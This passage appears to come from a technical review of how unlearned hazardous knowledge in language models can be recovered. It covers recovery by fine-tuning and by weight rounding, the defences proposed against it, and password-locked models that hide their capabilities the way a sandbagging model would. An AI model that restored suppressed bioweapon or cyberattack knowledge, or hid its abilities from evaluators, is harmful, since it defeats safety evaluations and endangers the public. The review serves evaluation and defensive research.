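Khan and Sohel also treat the inequality as a lower bound on how much knowledge returns when someone rounds the weights. That does not follow, because rounding may not move the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the forgotten text, whereas fine-tuning on that text is designed to do so.

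### Retraining on the removed material

The most direct relearning test fine-tunes the model on some of what it was supposed to forget. Nguyen and colleagues did this with Zephyr-7B. They first applied NPO for 250 steps, with biology from WMDP as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The model then scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions. (They report one minus the accuracy, so their figure is 0.74.) They then trained it on samples from the forget set, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a batch size of four.

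After three passes through the data, accuracy rose to 51%. Increasing the number of samples to 60 raised it to 63%, close to the 65.5% that Li and colleagues had measured for Zephyr-7B before any unlearning. After correction for guessing, the estimated share of questions the model could answer without guessing was about 1% after unlearning, 35% after the first attack and 51% after the second, compared with 54% for the original model.

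Sixty examples make only 15 updates per pass, which is very little training for learning half the answers to a biology exam, so most of the gain probably comes from knowledge the model had kept. But the training samples came from the removed material, so they may have taught the model some of the answers. Only tests on facts held out of those samples can separate retained knowledge from newly learned answers.

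### Training on related text, or on something else entirely

A model can recover unlearned material without being trained on it again. Hu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then fine-tuned it on character descriptions written by a GPT model. The descriptions contained generic facts, such as Harry's date of birth, but the model then reproduced the unlearned passage. Łucki and colleagues (2024) found that text on other topics could also trigger recovery. Deeb and Roger found that training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews these results and uses the term benign relearning for recovery caused by training on harmless data that contains none of the target content.

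Khan and Sohel provide a cleaner case, because their fine-tuning data could not have taught the missing facts. They used TOFU, a benchmark of question-answer pairs about fictional authors. Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned the whole set, then unlearned 400 of the pairs. Khan and Sohel fine-tuned the unlearned model for 50 steps on 200 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that contains nothing about these authors. In a separate test, they rounded the weights to 4 bits.

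| Method | Accuracy on retained authors | Accuracy on forgotten authors | After 50 steps on Alpaca | After 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.521 | 0.028 | 0.436 | 0.262 |
| SCRUB | 0.526 | 0.037 | 0.113 | 0.212 |
| SalUn | 0.541 | 0.011 | 0.222 | 0.051 |
| DurableUn-SAF | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

SCRUB is gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model, and SalUn changes only the weights that most influence the data to be forgotten. DurableUn-SAF is Khan and Sohel's own defence. NPO and RMU failed to unlearn anything in this setup, leaving accuracy on the authors they were meant to forget at 0.636 and 0.580. If the model had roughly the same accuracy before gradient ascent, 50 steps of unrelated training restored about 70% of the accuracy that gradient ascent had removed.

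The experiment is limited as evidence about hazardous knowledge. The model had recently learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, whereas it would have picked up virology throughout pretraining, perhaps from thousands of documents. NPO and RMU also never worked in this experiment, so their results can't show how well they resist unrelated training.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

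The last column of the table covers quantization, which involves no training. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model takes less memory and runs faster. Khan and Sohel's 4-bit simulation divides the largest weight in each row by 7 to get that row's step size, then rounds every weight in the row to the nearest multiple of that step.

Rounding a model's weights can cancel a small edit. Suppose the largest weight in a row is 0.7, so the rounding step is 0.1, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.32 to 0.27. Both values round to 0.3, so the rounded weight is the same with or without unlearning.

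Gradient ascent's accuracy on the forgotten authors rose from 0.028 to 0.262 after rounding. GradDiff, which restrains gradient ascent with a loss on retained data, had the lowest score of any method at full precision, 0.008, but rose to 0.151, the largest relative increase. Accuracy on the retained authors hardly changed, so rounding restored forgotten answers without doing general damage. SalUn's apparent robustness in the table is partly luck, since its score after rounding was 0.147 and 0.102 with two other random seeds.

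These figures depend heavily on the setup. Khan and Sohel did their unlearning in a low-rank adapter and simulated the rounding. When they merged the adapter into the model and used real quantization software, the accuracy of the model unlearned with gradient ascent fell from 0.070 to 0.014 at 4 bits instead of recovering. At 8 bits it rose to 0.110. They note that Zhang and colleagues, using a different procedure, did find that quantization weakens unlearning in merged models.

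The simulated 8-bit rounding seems to have broken the models' answers in general. After it, every method scored 0.000 on the authors the models were meant to forget, including the NPO model, which had never forgotten them and scored 0.636 before rounding and 0.613 at the coarser 4-bit precision. Khan and Sohel instead conclude from the zeros that 8-bit rounding is harmless.

Even so, the test takes almost no effort to run. Many people who download an open-weight model will run it in 4 bits, so an evaluator who tests it only at full precision has tested different weights from the ones they use.

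### Why unrelated training can undo unlearning

The obvious explanation for benign relearning is that the relearning text shares a topic with the unlearned material. For example, descriptions of Harry Potter bring back knowledge of Harry Potter. Results from the BLUR benchmark seemed to confirm this. BLUR sorts relearning texts into three tiers by how close they are to the unlearned topic, and the closer tiers brought back more of the unlearned knowledge.

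Yoon and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The tiers differed in size, so a single pass gave the larger ones more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so a score taken at the end of a pass can miss the peak. When they gave every tier the same number of steps and recorded each tier's best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter benchmark, even "lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as text about Harry Potter.

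Yoon and colleagues proposed shared syntax as the cause and tested this on TOFU with Llama-2-7b-chat. After the model had unlearned ten authors, they tested whether relearning would make it give an author's full name again when a question supplied only details such as the place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second contained full-name questions about different authors, whom the model was meant to remember. They scored the similarity of two strings by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer string, then subtracting the result from 1. The second set was much more similar to the test questions (0.45) than the first was (0.23).

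Relearning on full-name questions about other people consistently restored more names than relearning on different questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored no names, however long the relearning went on, even though many of them include the author's name. The full-name questions about other people restored the names within a few updates. SCRUB had suppressed the names sooner than the other methods, but the full-name questions restored them completely.

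To see why, Yoon and colleagues split each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is") and a keyword (the name). During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. As with shallow refusals, training can make the whole answer unlikely by suppressing the stock opening while leaving the name comparatively unaffected. Once training on any data in the same format has restored the opening, the model can produce the name again.

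If this is right, varied wording in the forget set should make unlearning last longer. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions before unlearning. The losses on template and name then rose together, and after 50 steps of unlearning, training the model on the same-format questions did not bring the names back. With the paraphrases, the model also kept more of what it was supposed to keep, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16 on the retained authors. This is good evidence for their account, because they changed the supposed cause and the effect went away. Unlearning also did more than refusal training in their experiments, since models that had only learned to refuse the target questions were far easier to restore than unlearned ones.

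Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, looked for the cause in the weights. Nobody can read individual facts off the weights of a large language model, so the researchers used two-layer networks small enough to read. Each network learned a logical formula made of clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", and had to answer yes if any clause held. One clause stood for the hazardous fact. The researchers tuned each unlearning method until the network never recognised that clause but still recognised the others, much as a developer looks for settings that reduce the WMDP score to chance without lowering the MMLU score.

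They compared gradient ascent with two other methods. Task-vector erasure trains a copy of the network further on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. Distillation trains a student network to imitate the original on harmless data only. The table gives the median number of passes through the data before a network again recognised the target clause 80% of the time. It also gives the share of runs trained only on other clauses that did not reach that rate within 60 passes.

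| Method | Training on the target clause | Training on other clauses only | Never recovered on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | 17 | – | 100% |

Gradient ascent and task-vector erasure left the weights that encoded the target clause pointing in almost exactly the same direction as before. After distillation, those weights showed no similarity to the old ones, and training on unrelated data never restored the clause. Recovery from unrelated data therefore seems to depend on what remains of the old encoding. Even when the encoding remains, recovery is not guaranteed, since the clause stayed suppressed in more than half the runs after gradient ascent.

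Kodama and colleagues then checked whether the recovering weights drifted at random or moved back toward their values before erasure. They measured how much of the weight change during relearning lay along the same line as the change made by erasure. In the networks with task-vector erasure, the share averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. A random direction in four dimensions, the size of a typical clause, would give about 0.42. The measure has no sign, so it can't distinguish moving back from moving further away, but most of these networks did recognise the clause again, which suggests that the weights moved back. The measure also doesn't show how far they moved. Relearning on unrelated clauses therefore appears to reverse the edit, though possibly only in part.

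The two explanations mostly concern different steps of one process. Yoon and colleagues identify the data that trigger recovery, while Kodama and colleagues describe where the weights go once it starts. Yoon and colleagues also found that, in the unlearned model, gradients from same-format questions pointed in nearly the same direction as gradients from the forgotten questions. This connects the two explanations, because training on same-format questions would push the weights back along the path they took during unlearning.

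The two explanations imply different fixes. If stock phrasing is the main cause, paraphrasing the forget set should help a lot. If the old encoding is still there, paraphrasing blocks only the easiest way to recover the knowledge. Recovery also happened with the logical formulas, which have no phrasing, and this supports the second explanation. Khan and Sohel's Alpaca result somewhat supports it too, since general instructions share TOFU's question-and-answer form but few of its stock sentences, although they did not measure the similarity. However, a two-layer network that checks logical clauses is very different from a language model, and Kodama and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their findings carry over.

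### Defences that report much smaller recovery

Nguyen and colleagues and Khan and Sohel each propose a way to make unlearning last, and both report large improvements. Their main experiments cover different attacks:

| Attack | Nguyen and colleagues: WMDP biology accuracy | Khan and Sohel: accuracy on forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|
| Removed material, three passes | 26% (undefended: 51%) | Not tried |
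| Removed material, 60 samples | 36% (undefended: 63%) | Not tried |
| Related text | Not tried | Not tried |
| Unrelated text | Not tried | 0.000 (gradient ascent: 0.436) |
| 4-bit rounding | Not tried | 0.044 (gradient ascent: 0.262) |

DurableUn-SAF extends gradient ascent by raising the forget loss in two places at once, at the weights θ and at their rounded version *Q*(θ):

*L* = −*L*_f(θ) − α *L*_f(*Q*(θ)) + λ *L*_r(θ)

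Here *L*_f and *L*_r are the ordinary losses on the forget and retain sets. The extra term is meant to flatten the loss surface, so that a small change in the weights no longer brings the forgotten text back. With this term, the score after rounding the weights stayed between 0.042 and 0.045 across three seeds, and the real quantization software gave similar figures.

The model also forgets nearly everything else in the benchmark. Its accuracy on the authors it was supposed to remember is 0.045, about the same as on those it was supposed to forget. Khan and Sohel varied α to look for a compromise. At α = 1 the model still answered 27.5% of the questions it was supposed to forget and only 31.7% of those it was supposed to retain, and at α = 1.5 both figures fell below 5%. The zero after Alpaca training is therefore weak evidence of selective removal, because a model that can't answer questions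 of this kind at all would score the same. Khan and Sohel describe the result as an existence proof, not a system ready for use.

Image generators show a similar trade-off. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) restored many "erased" concepts with a few example images. The two erasure methods that best resisted this also produced by far the worst pictures.

BECON, a method from Nguyen and colleagues, is a form of immunization, which tries to make a released model hard to fine-tune for one particular purpose. It makes two additions to NPO. The first is a penalty on how much a single small step would lower an attacker's loss. For a step of length ρ, that drop is about ρ times the slope, so the penalty puts the released model on a plateau. The second addition increases the condition number of the attacker's loss, which is the ratio of its sharpest curvature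 to its gentlest. A high condition number makes the loss resemble a long, narrow valley, where the step size has to suit the narrow direction and progress along the valley is therefore slow.

In their theory, slow relearning requires both, and a test on harmful requests supported this. When they fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems mixed with 20% harmful examples, it gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test questions. The condition-number term alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. The proofs assume a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who uses the full dataset at every step. Neither assumption holds for a real language model, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

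In the unlearning test, the biology score stayed at 26% after three passes of fine-tuning with BECON, but rose to 51% with plain NPO. This is a strong result against the most direct attack, which Khan and Sohel did not try. Three passes is a short attack, though, and Nguyen and colleagues ran longer ones on the harmful-request version of their defence, with an attacker who used only harmful data. The rate of harmful answers was 1.0% after 5 passes, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100, when two rival defences were at about 55%. Higher learning rates broke the defence in much the same way. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

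They do not report a similarly long attack on the unlearned model. If it behaves the same way, immunization could mislead an evaluator twice, because NPO lowers the unmodified model's score and the plateau lowers the result of a short relearning test. An attacker with a larger budget might still get most of the knowledge back.

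## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

A higher score after fine-tuning shows suppression only if the training did not supply the answers, and the samples of removed biology that Nguyen and colleagues used for training may have supplied some. A model with no knowledge of virology would also score higher on a virology test after being trained on the subject. To find out how much of a gain came from knowledge already in the weights, an experimenter can keep the test answers out of the training data, or give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

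### Training on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger make a model unlearn a set of facts and split that set at random into two parts, T and V. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V, so the fine-tuning data doesn't contain the answers being tested. The facts have to be independent, so that someone who knew all of T still couldn't guess V. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If fine-tuning on T brings back facts in V, those facts were still in the weights.

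Their definition of removal is strict. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the original model and *U* the unlearning procedure. The information is gone only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the unlearned weights should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so accuracy on V stands in for it.

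Some WMDP questions rely on the same fact or skill, so Deeb and Roger cut the benchmark's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785. They also used MMLU questions grouped by subject, the years of twentieth-century events, and invented birthdays that they first taught the model. In each run, they trained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and ordinary training on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. Their measure is the recovery rate:

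recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. This rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% after training, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or roughly 79% of the original's knowledge after correcting for guessing.

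The retain loss doesn't explain why so much knowledge survived. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, training on T still restored most of the accuracy on the questions about years.

For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%, which is not far above guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they recommend testing unlearning on pretrained knowledge. Knowledge taught by fine-tuning isn't always hard to recover, since Khan and Sohel recovered many answers about invented authors that their model had learned this way.

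The birthday result was also sensitive to small errors in the dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and with that version the training did recover the information. Correcting the duplicates reversed the finding for two of the three methods.

Deeb and Roger checked whether the birthdays were independent by giving the same training to a model that had never learned them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, and picking the best of many runs can raise a model that is only guessing several points above the expected 25%. They could not run this check on the pretrained facts because every copy of Llama 3 was already trained on text about them, so the independence of those facts depends on how well they filtered the questions.

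The test might also miss knowledge that a model hides one fact at a time. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The knowledge therefore had to still be in the weights. In a password-locked model, the password provides the same guarantee. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on other people's birthdays stayed at 82%. Training on T raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%.

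Even so, a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might defeat the test. So while high accuracy on V is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is gone. The test also works only for facts that reveal nothing about one another, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into parts like that.

### A method that holds up better on this test

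Xiao, Xu and colleagues used the same split in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) to study why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They recorded a model's activations on the text to be forgotten and found that most of the variation lay along a few directions, which they call the dominant components. Many texts share these directions, while the remaining minor components carry details specific to one text. The usual unlearning methods mostly change the dominant components, and training on T often reversed more than 90% of that change.

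Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of the change along component *k* that *n* steps of relearning undo:

recoveryₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σₖ² *n*)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component and *c* is a constant. If *c*σₖ²*n* is 3 for a dominant component, relearning undoes 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it undoes about 3%.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the minor components instead. The strongest baseline already combined two other techniques, one that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions and one that filters the weight updates. The table shows the effect of adding MCU to this baseline. The matched rows compare versions of the models that had unlearned to about the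 same degree.

| Subject | Comparison | Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after training on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Main | Baseline | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Cybersecurity | Main | With MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Matched | Baseline | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | Matched | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | Matched | Baseline | 23.2% | 29.6% |
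| Biology | Matched | With MCU | 22.8% | 25.4% |

In the main cybersecurity comparison, the baseline regained 17.0 points and the MCU model regained 5.7, about a third as much. But the baseline started below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain was only a return to that level. With matched starting points, the gains were 15.3 and 8.7 points, so MCU still helped, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

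The tests are small, since a fifth of the question sets comes to about 41 questions in cybersecurity and 29 in biology. Xiao and colleagues score the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. This is steadier than counting correct answers, but a four-point difference on 29 questions is still weak evidence. Their fuller results also include a rival technique that did better than MCU on cybersecurity, ending at 28.5%, and worse on biology, ending at 31.4% against 26.4% in the main runs.

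One of Deeb and Roger's weaker baselines shows why the original model also needs to be trained on T before it is compared with the unlearned one. After gradient ascent and then training on T, the model answered 69.0% of the held-out biology questions correctly, compared with 64.0% for the original model before any unlearning. The extra points can't simply be recovered knowledge. The model may have become more practised at the format or more confident in its answers, or T may have contained hints about the held-out answers. Their recovery rate allows for this because they train the original model on T as well.

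### Comparing with a model that never learned the material

A direct way to measure what fine-tuning teaches is to fine-tune a model that has no hazardous knowledge to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such models by filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining text. They compared these models, which have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, with an unfiltered model of the same design.

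The filter starts with a list of key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. In the first 500 billion tokens, the researchers dropped every document containing two or more of these terms, 8.42% of the total. For the last 50 billion, they used either a strong filter, which applied the same rule, or a weak filter, which passed the flagged documents to ModernBERT, a small text classifier, and dropped only those classified as hazardous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used in training. The models trained on filtered data showed no clear loss of general abilities.

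On WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the strongly filtered one 39.9%. The second score is well above the 25% expected from guessing because the answer options contain clues. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. After the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, the scores fell to 43.2% and 34.7%. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored about as well as guessing.

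A model that is merely ignorant of the material should score above 25%, because it can still use clues in the answer options. An unlearned model that scores 26% on the full biology set is probably doing worse than if it had never read the material, because it fails to use even those clues. A score that close to chance may be a sign that someone has tampered with the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous-topic documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, more than ten times that of the best safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, which is encyclopaedia text outside biology. This left the filtered models' scores unchanged. It quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the activations for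 hazardous text much as RMU does. As in Khan and Sohel's Alpaca test, the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken models must have survived in the weights.

They also measured how much practice with the test format raises scores. Training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with hazardous biology filtered out, raised the unfiltered model's score on the harder questions by 2.1 points and the weakly filtered model's by 2.0. The similar gain in the weakly filtered model shows that the improvement came from test practice, though an evaluator who looked only at the unfiltered model might attribute it to recovered knowledge.

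Models trained on filtered data lack the removed facts but can use them once someone supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. The researchers also say that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many in absolute terms, and that good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time.

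Few evaluators will have a control this good. The project's pretraining runs cost up to $476,000 in computing, even though the models performed well below others of their size. A developer is unlikely to pretrain a frontier model twice to find out how unlearning changed it, so the control will usually be smaller than the model being tested or differ from it in some other way.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

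Psychologists have long measured forgotten knowledge by how much faster a person relearns something than learns it for the first time, a difference they call savings. Researchers can measure savings in models by counting training steps. *Lost but not erased* (2026) does this with speech models that had learned one language before moving to another. It counts the steps the models need to reach a chosen accuracy in the first language, and reports that the earlier exposure gave them an advantage.

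*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compares facts that a model had learned and largely forgotten with matched facts that it had never learned. The model relearned the forgotten facts faster in all three runs, by an average of 0.177 nats, a unit of log probability. To check whether this advantage came only from practice at answering the same question, whatever the answer, the study also included facts for which the model had earlier learned a wrong answer. These showed no advantage over the never-learned facts (−0.002 nats), so the faster relearning seems to come from having learned the particular answer.

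Relearning speed is weaker evidence of recovered knowledge than accuracy on held-out facts. The number of steps depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the target accuracy. Deeb and Roger add that relearning time has no reliable baseline. Recovery in 50 steps can't be called fast or slow without knowing how long a model that never learned the facts would take. That comparison helps only if the two models would otherwise learn equally easily.

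Comparison with an ignorant control can fail badly, as Kodama and colleagues found in their two-layer networks. When they trained the networks on all the clauses together, the networks that had undergone gradient ascent recognised the erased clause again after a median of 9 passes. None of the distilled networks did so within 60 passes, although the clause was in their training data. Kodama and colleagues suggest that a distilled network's new encoding doesn't easily accommodate another clause. An experimenter who used distilled networks as the ignorant control would greatly overestimate how much the gradient-ascent networks had remembered.

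The error can also go the other way with defences that slow relearning, such as BECON. Deeb and Roger applied their test to another such defence, RepNoise, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same held-out accuracy as fine-tuning the original model. A test that counted steps at one learning rate could have passed RepNoise. Relearning speed is still a useful measure for skills, which have no independent facts to hold out.

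### Splitting a gain into two parts

Suppose a suppressed model and a control that never had the knowledge both score 27% on a hazardous-knowledge test. (These numbers are invented.) Both then get the same fine-tuning. The suppressed model rises to 64%, a gain of 37 points, and the control rises to 32%, a gain of 5. A first estimate of the recovered part is

recovered ≈ 37 − 5 = 32 points

with the other 5 points newly taught. Practice with the test format lifts both models, so the subtraction largely removes it.

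The estimate is approximate, partly because the recovered and taught parts overlap. Training may teach a fact that the suppressed model would have recovered anyway, and the subtraction counts that fact as taught. After correction for guessing, the control learned about 7% of the facts it lacked. If the same training also covers 7% of the facts missing from the suppressed model, regardless of which ones it would have recovered anyway, the recovered part is about 34 points.

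A larger error could make the estimate of recovered knowledge too high. The suppressed model probably kept some neighbouring biology that a filter would have removed from the control, and that background may help it learn new facts. If newly taught facts account for 10 points of its gain instead of 5, only 27 points were recovered. The control's gain doesn't show how much the background helps, because the control lacks it. Sampling error matters less. With about 1,270 questions, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is around 2.6 points.

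Someone deciding whether to release the weights should count all 37 points. A correct answer about a pathogen is equally useful whether fine-tuning recovered it or taught it, and the understatement *U(b)* includes both. The split matters to this decision mainly because it affects the budget an attacker needs. Teaching the 5 points takes data that contain the answers, while harmless text might recover some of the other 32.

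Someone judging whether unlearning removed the knowledge has to separate what fine-tuning recovered from what it newly taught. If the control had also gained 37 points, the fine-tuning would have given no sign that any knowledge survived the unlearning, but the model would still be just as dangerous afterwards.

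## Password-locked models as a controlled test

The subtraction in the last example requires a control model that never had the knowledge, and few evaluators can get one. Password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password, offer another way to test fine-tuning against a known level of ability. The experimenter can measure the model's full ability with the password, then measure how much of that ability fine-tuning brings out without it.

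Natural cases of hidden capability are hard to study this way. Greenblatt and colleagues note that researchers know of only a few. Perez and colleagues described one in 2022, in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. People usually discover a natural case only after finding a prompt that brings the capability out, so the known cases are probably those where the capability is easy to elicit. It is also often unclear in these cases whether fine-tuning brought out an ability or taught it.

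### Building the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues start with a strong model and a much weaker one. They fine-tune the strong model on two sets of examples:

*D*_lock = {(*x*, *y*) : *y* ~ π_weak(*x*)} ∪ {(*pwd* + *x* + *pwd*, *y*) : *y* ~ π_strong(*x*)}

Here *x* is a problem, *y* is an answer, and *y* ~ π(*x*) means that the model π wrote the answer. If the problem asks for a program that sorts a list, the training data gives the weak model's faulty program when the problem appears alone, and a working program when the password appears before and after the problem. The model being trained learns to imitate both answers.

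The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To stop the model from treating any odd sentence as the password, the researchers added a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", to 80% of the examples with weak answers.

The training examples that contain the password still require the strong ability, so the model can't fit the training data by losing it. Unlearning doesn't rule this out, because its retain set covers only other material.

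The weak answers came from small Pythia models that the researchers had first fine-tuned to imitate the strong model. Without this step, the small models often made no real attempt at the task. The locked model therefore produces failed attempts, which look more like inability than refusals do.

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
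| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (the MATH dataset) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct letters |

The researchers divided each set of problems into four parts. They used 10% to train the weak model, 40% to install the lock, 30% to try to remove it, and 20% for testing. The demonstrations for removing the lock therefore included no test problems and no problems the model had seen while learning the lock.

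The ceiling is the locked model's test score with the password, *P*. If *S* is its score without the password and *C* its score after fine-tuning, then

share of the gap recovered = (*C* − *S*) / (*P* − *S*)

A model that scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 55% after fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the gap. The share can go slightly above 100%, because fine-tuning may teach the model something new or make it answer more carefully than it does with the password.

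### One demonstration or a few hundred

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of that gain must have come from ability the model already had. Each supervised run took about an hour on one GPU.

When training on one demonstration, the researchers repeated it between 256 and 1,024 times. They chose the number of passes that gave the best average test score, which slightly inflates the results.

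MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice example is less informative than a long answer and easier to memorise. The right letter out of four carries at most two bits of information, whereas every line of a full program shows the quality of answer the trainer wants. A model can also learn that the answer to one question is C without learning to answer other questions correctly.

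Fine-tuning on the reference critiques never reached the ceiling, however many the researchers used. In this task, the model explains a mistake that GPT-4 has planted in a program, and a critique counts as correct if a separate model judges it close enough in meaning to GPT-4's own explanation. The strong critic had gone through several rounds of preference training on that same measure of closeness, which took it further than supervised training on reference critiques does. When the researchers used the strong critic's critiques as demonstrations instead, fine-tuning came very close to the ceiling, which shows that the shortfall came from the demonstrations and not from the lock.

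The results hardly changed when the locked model imitated a different weak model. They also held when a change of setting replaced the password. In one version, the model solved problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text mathematical notation. Training on a few good Spanish solutions was enough to restore its performance in Spanish.

### Poor demonstrations

Good demonstrations may not exist for the tasks that evaluators care about most. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case by fine-tuning the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older, weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their ceiling, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues think the locked models beat Llama-7B because they couldn't fully copy its mistakes.

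An evaluator who sees the score level off could easily mistake the limit of what the demonstrations can bring out for the limit of the model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this point to Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3. Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to test its abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Claude 3 had abilities well beyond its predecessor's, this training might not have brought them out.

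The researchers also fine-tuned on the weak model's own answers, which should have had no effect, but correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. These answers contained little worth learning, so the extra training probably disturbed the lock. The effect is too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that some locks were fragile. The researchers had already rebuilt the MMLU lock to make it less sensitive to this kind of training.

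### Unlocking one subject unlocks others

An evaluator may have demonstrations for only some of a model's possible hidden capabilities. A biosecurity team, for instance, might be willing to write worked answers about ordinary laboratory methods but not about pathogens. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area and testing on the others. They divided MATH by topic and difficulty, and MMLU into science and technology, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. They also locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then unlocked it with demonstrations from only one.

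Training on demonstrations from some areas usually unlocked the others as fully as training on demonstrations from all of them. Transfer was perfect between areas of mathematics, which isn't surprising because a few examples had already unlocked the whole dataset, and less even between MMLU subjects. The transfer between programming and mathematics is better evidence that training on one task can expose a capability in another.

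The researchers then gave each area its own password and trained the model to answer badly when given another area's password. Demonstrations from one area still unlocked the rest about as well. They interpret this to mean that answering correctly in general remains more natural for the model than answering correctly only in biology. However, these locks were weaker than single-password locks, especially where areas were hard to tell apart, as with levels of difficulty in mathematics.

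When the researchers left one area out of the locking data, the model still performed badly in that area, and unlocking it with demonstrations from that area took about as much data as before. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will be easier to unlock with data from a subject the developer left out.

### When only rewards are available

If nobody can supply good demonstrations, an evaluator can still use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

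One method was expert iteration. In each round, the model writes an answer to each of 640 problems, and the 64 best answers become training examples for the next round. The other was iterated DPO, in which the model writes two answers to each of 1,100 problems, learns to prefer the correct one, and repeats the process with new answers. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques.

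Both methods depend on the locked model sometimes getting an answer right. If it solves 10% of the problems, a round of expert iteration produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training batch. If it solves 1%, about 6 of the 64 examples in the batch are correct, which is still ten times the model's usual rate. If it solves 0.1%, slightly more than half of the rounds produce no correct answers, so there is nothing useful to reinforce in those rounds.

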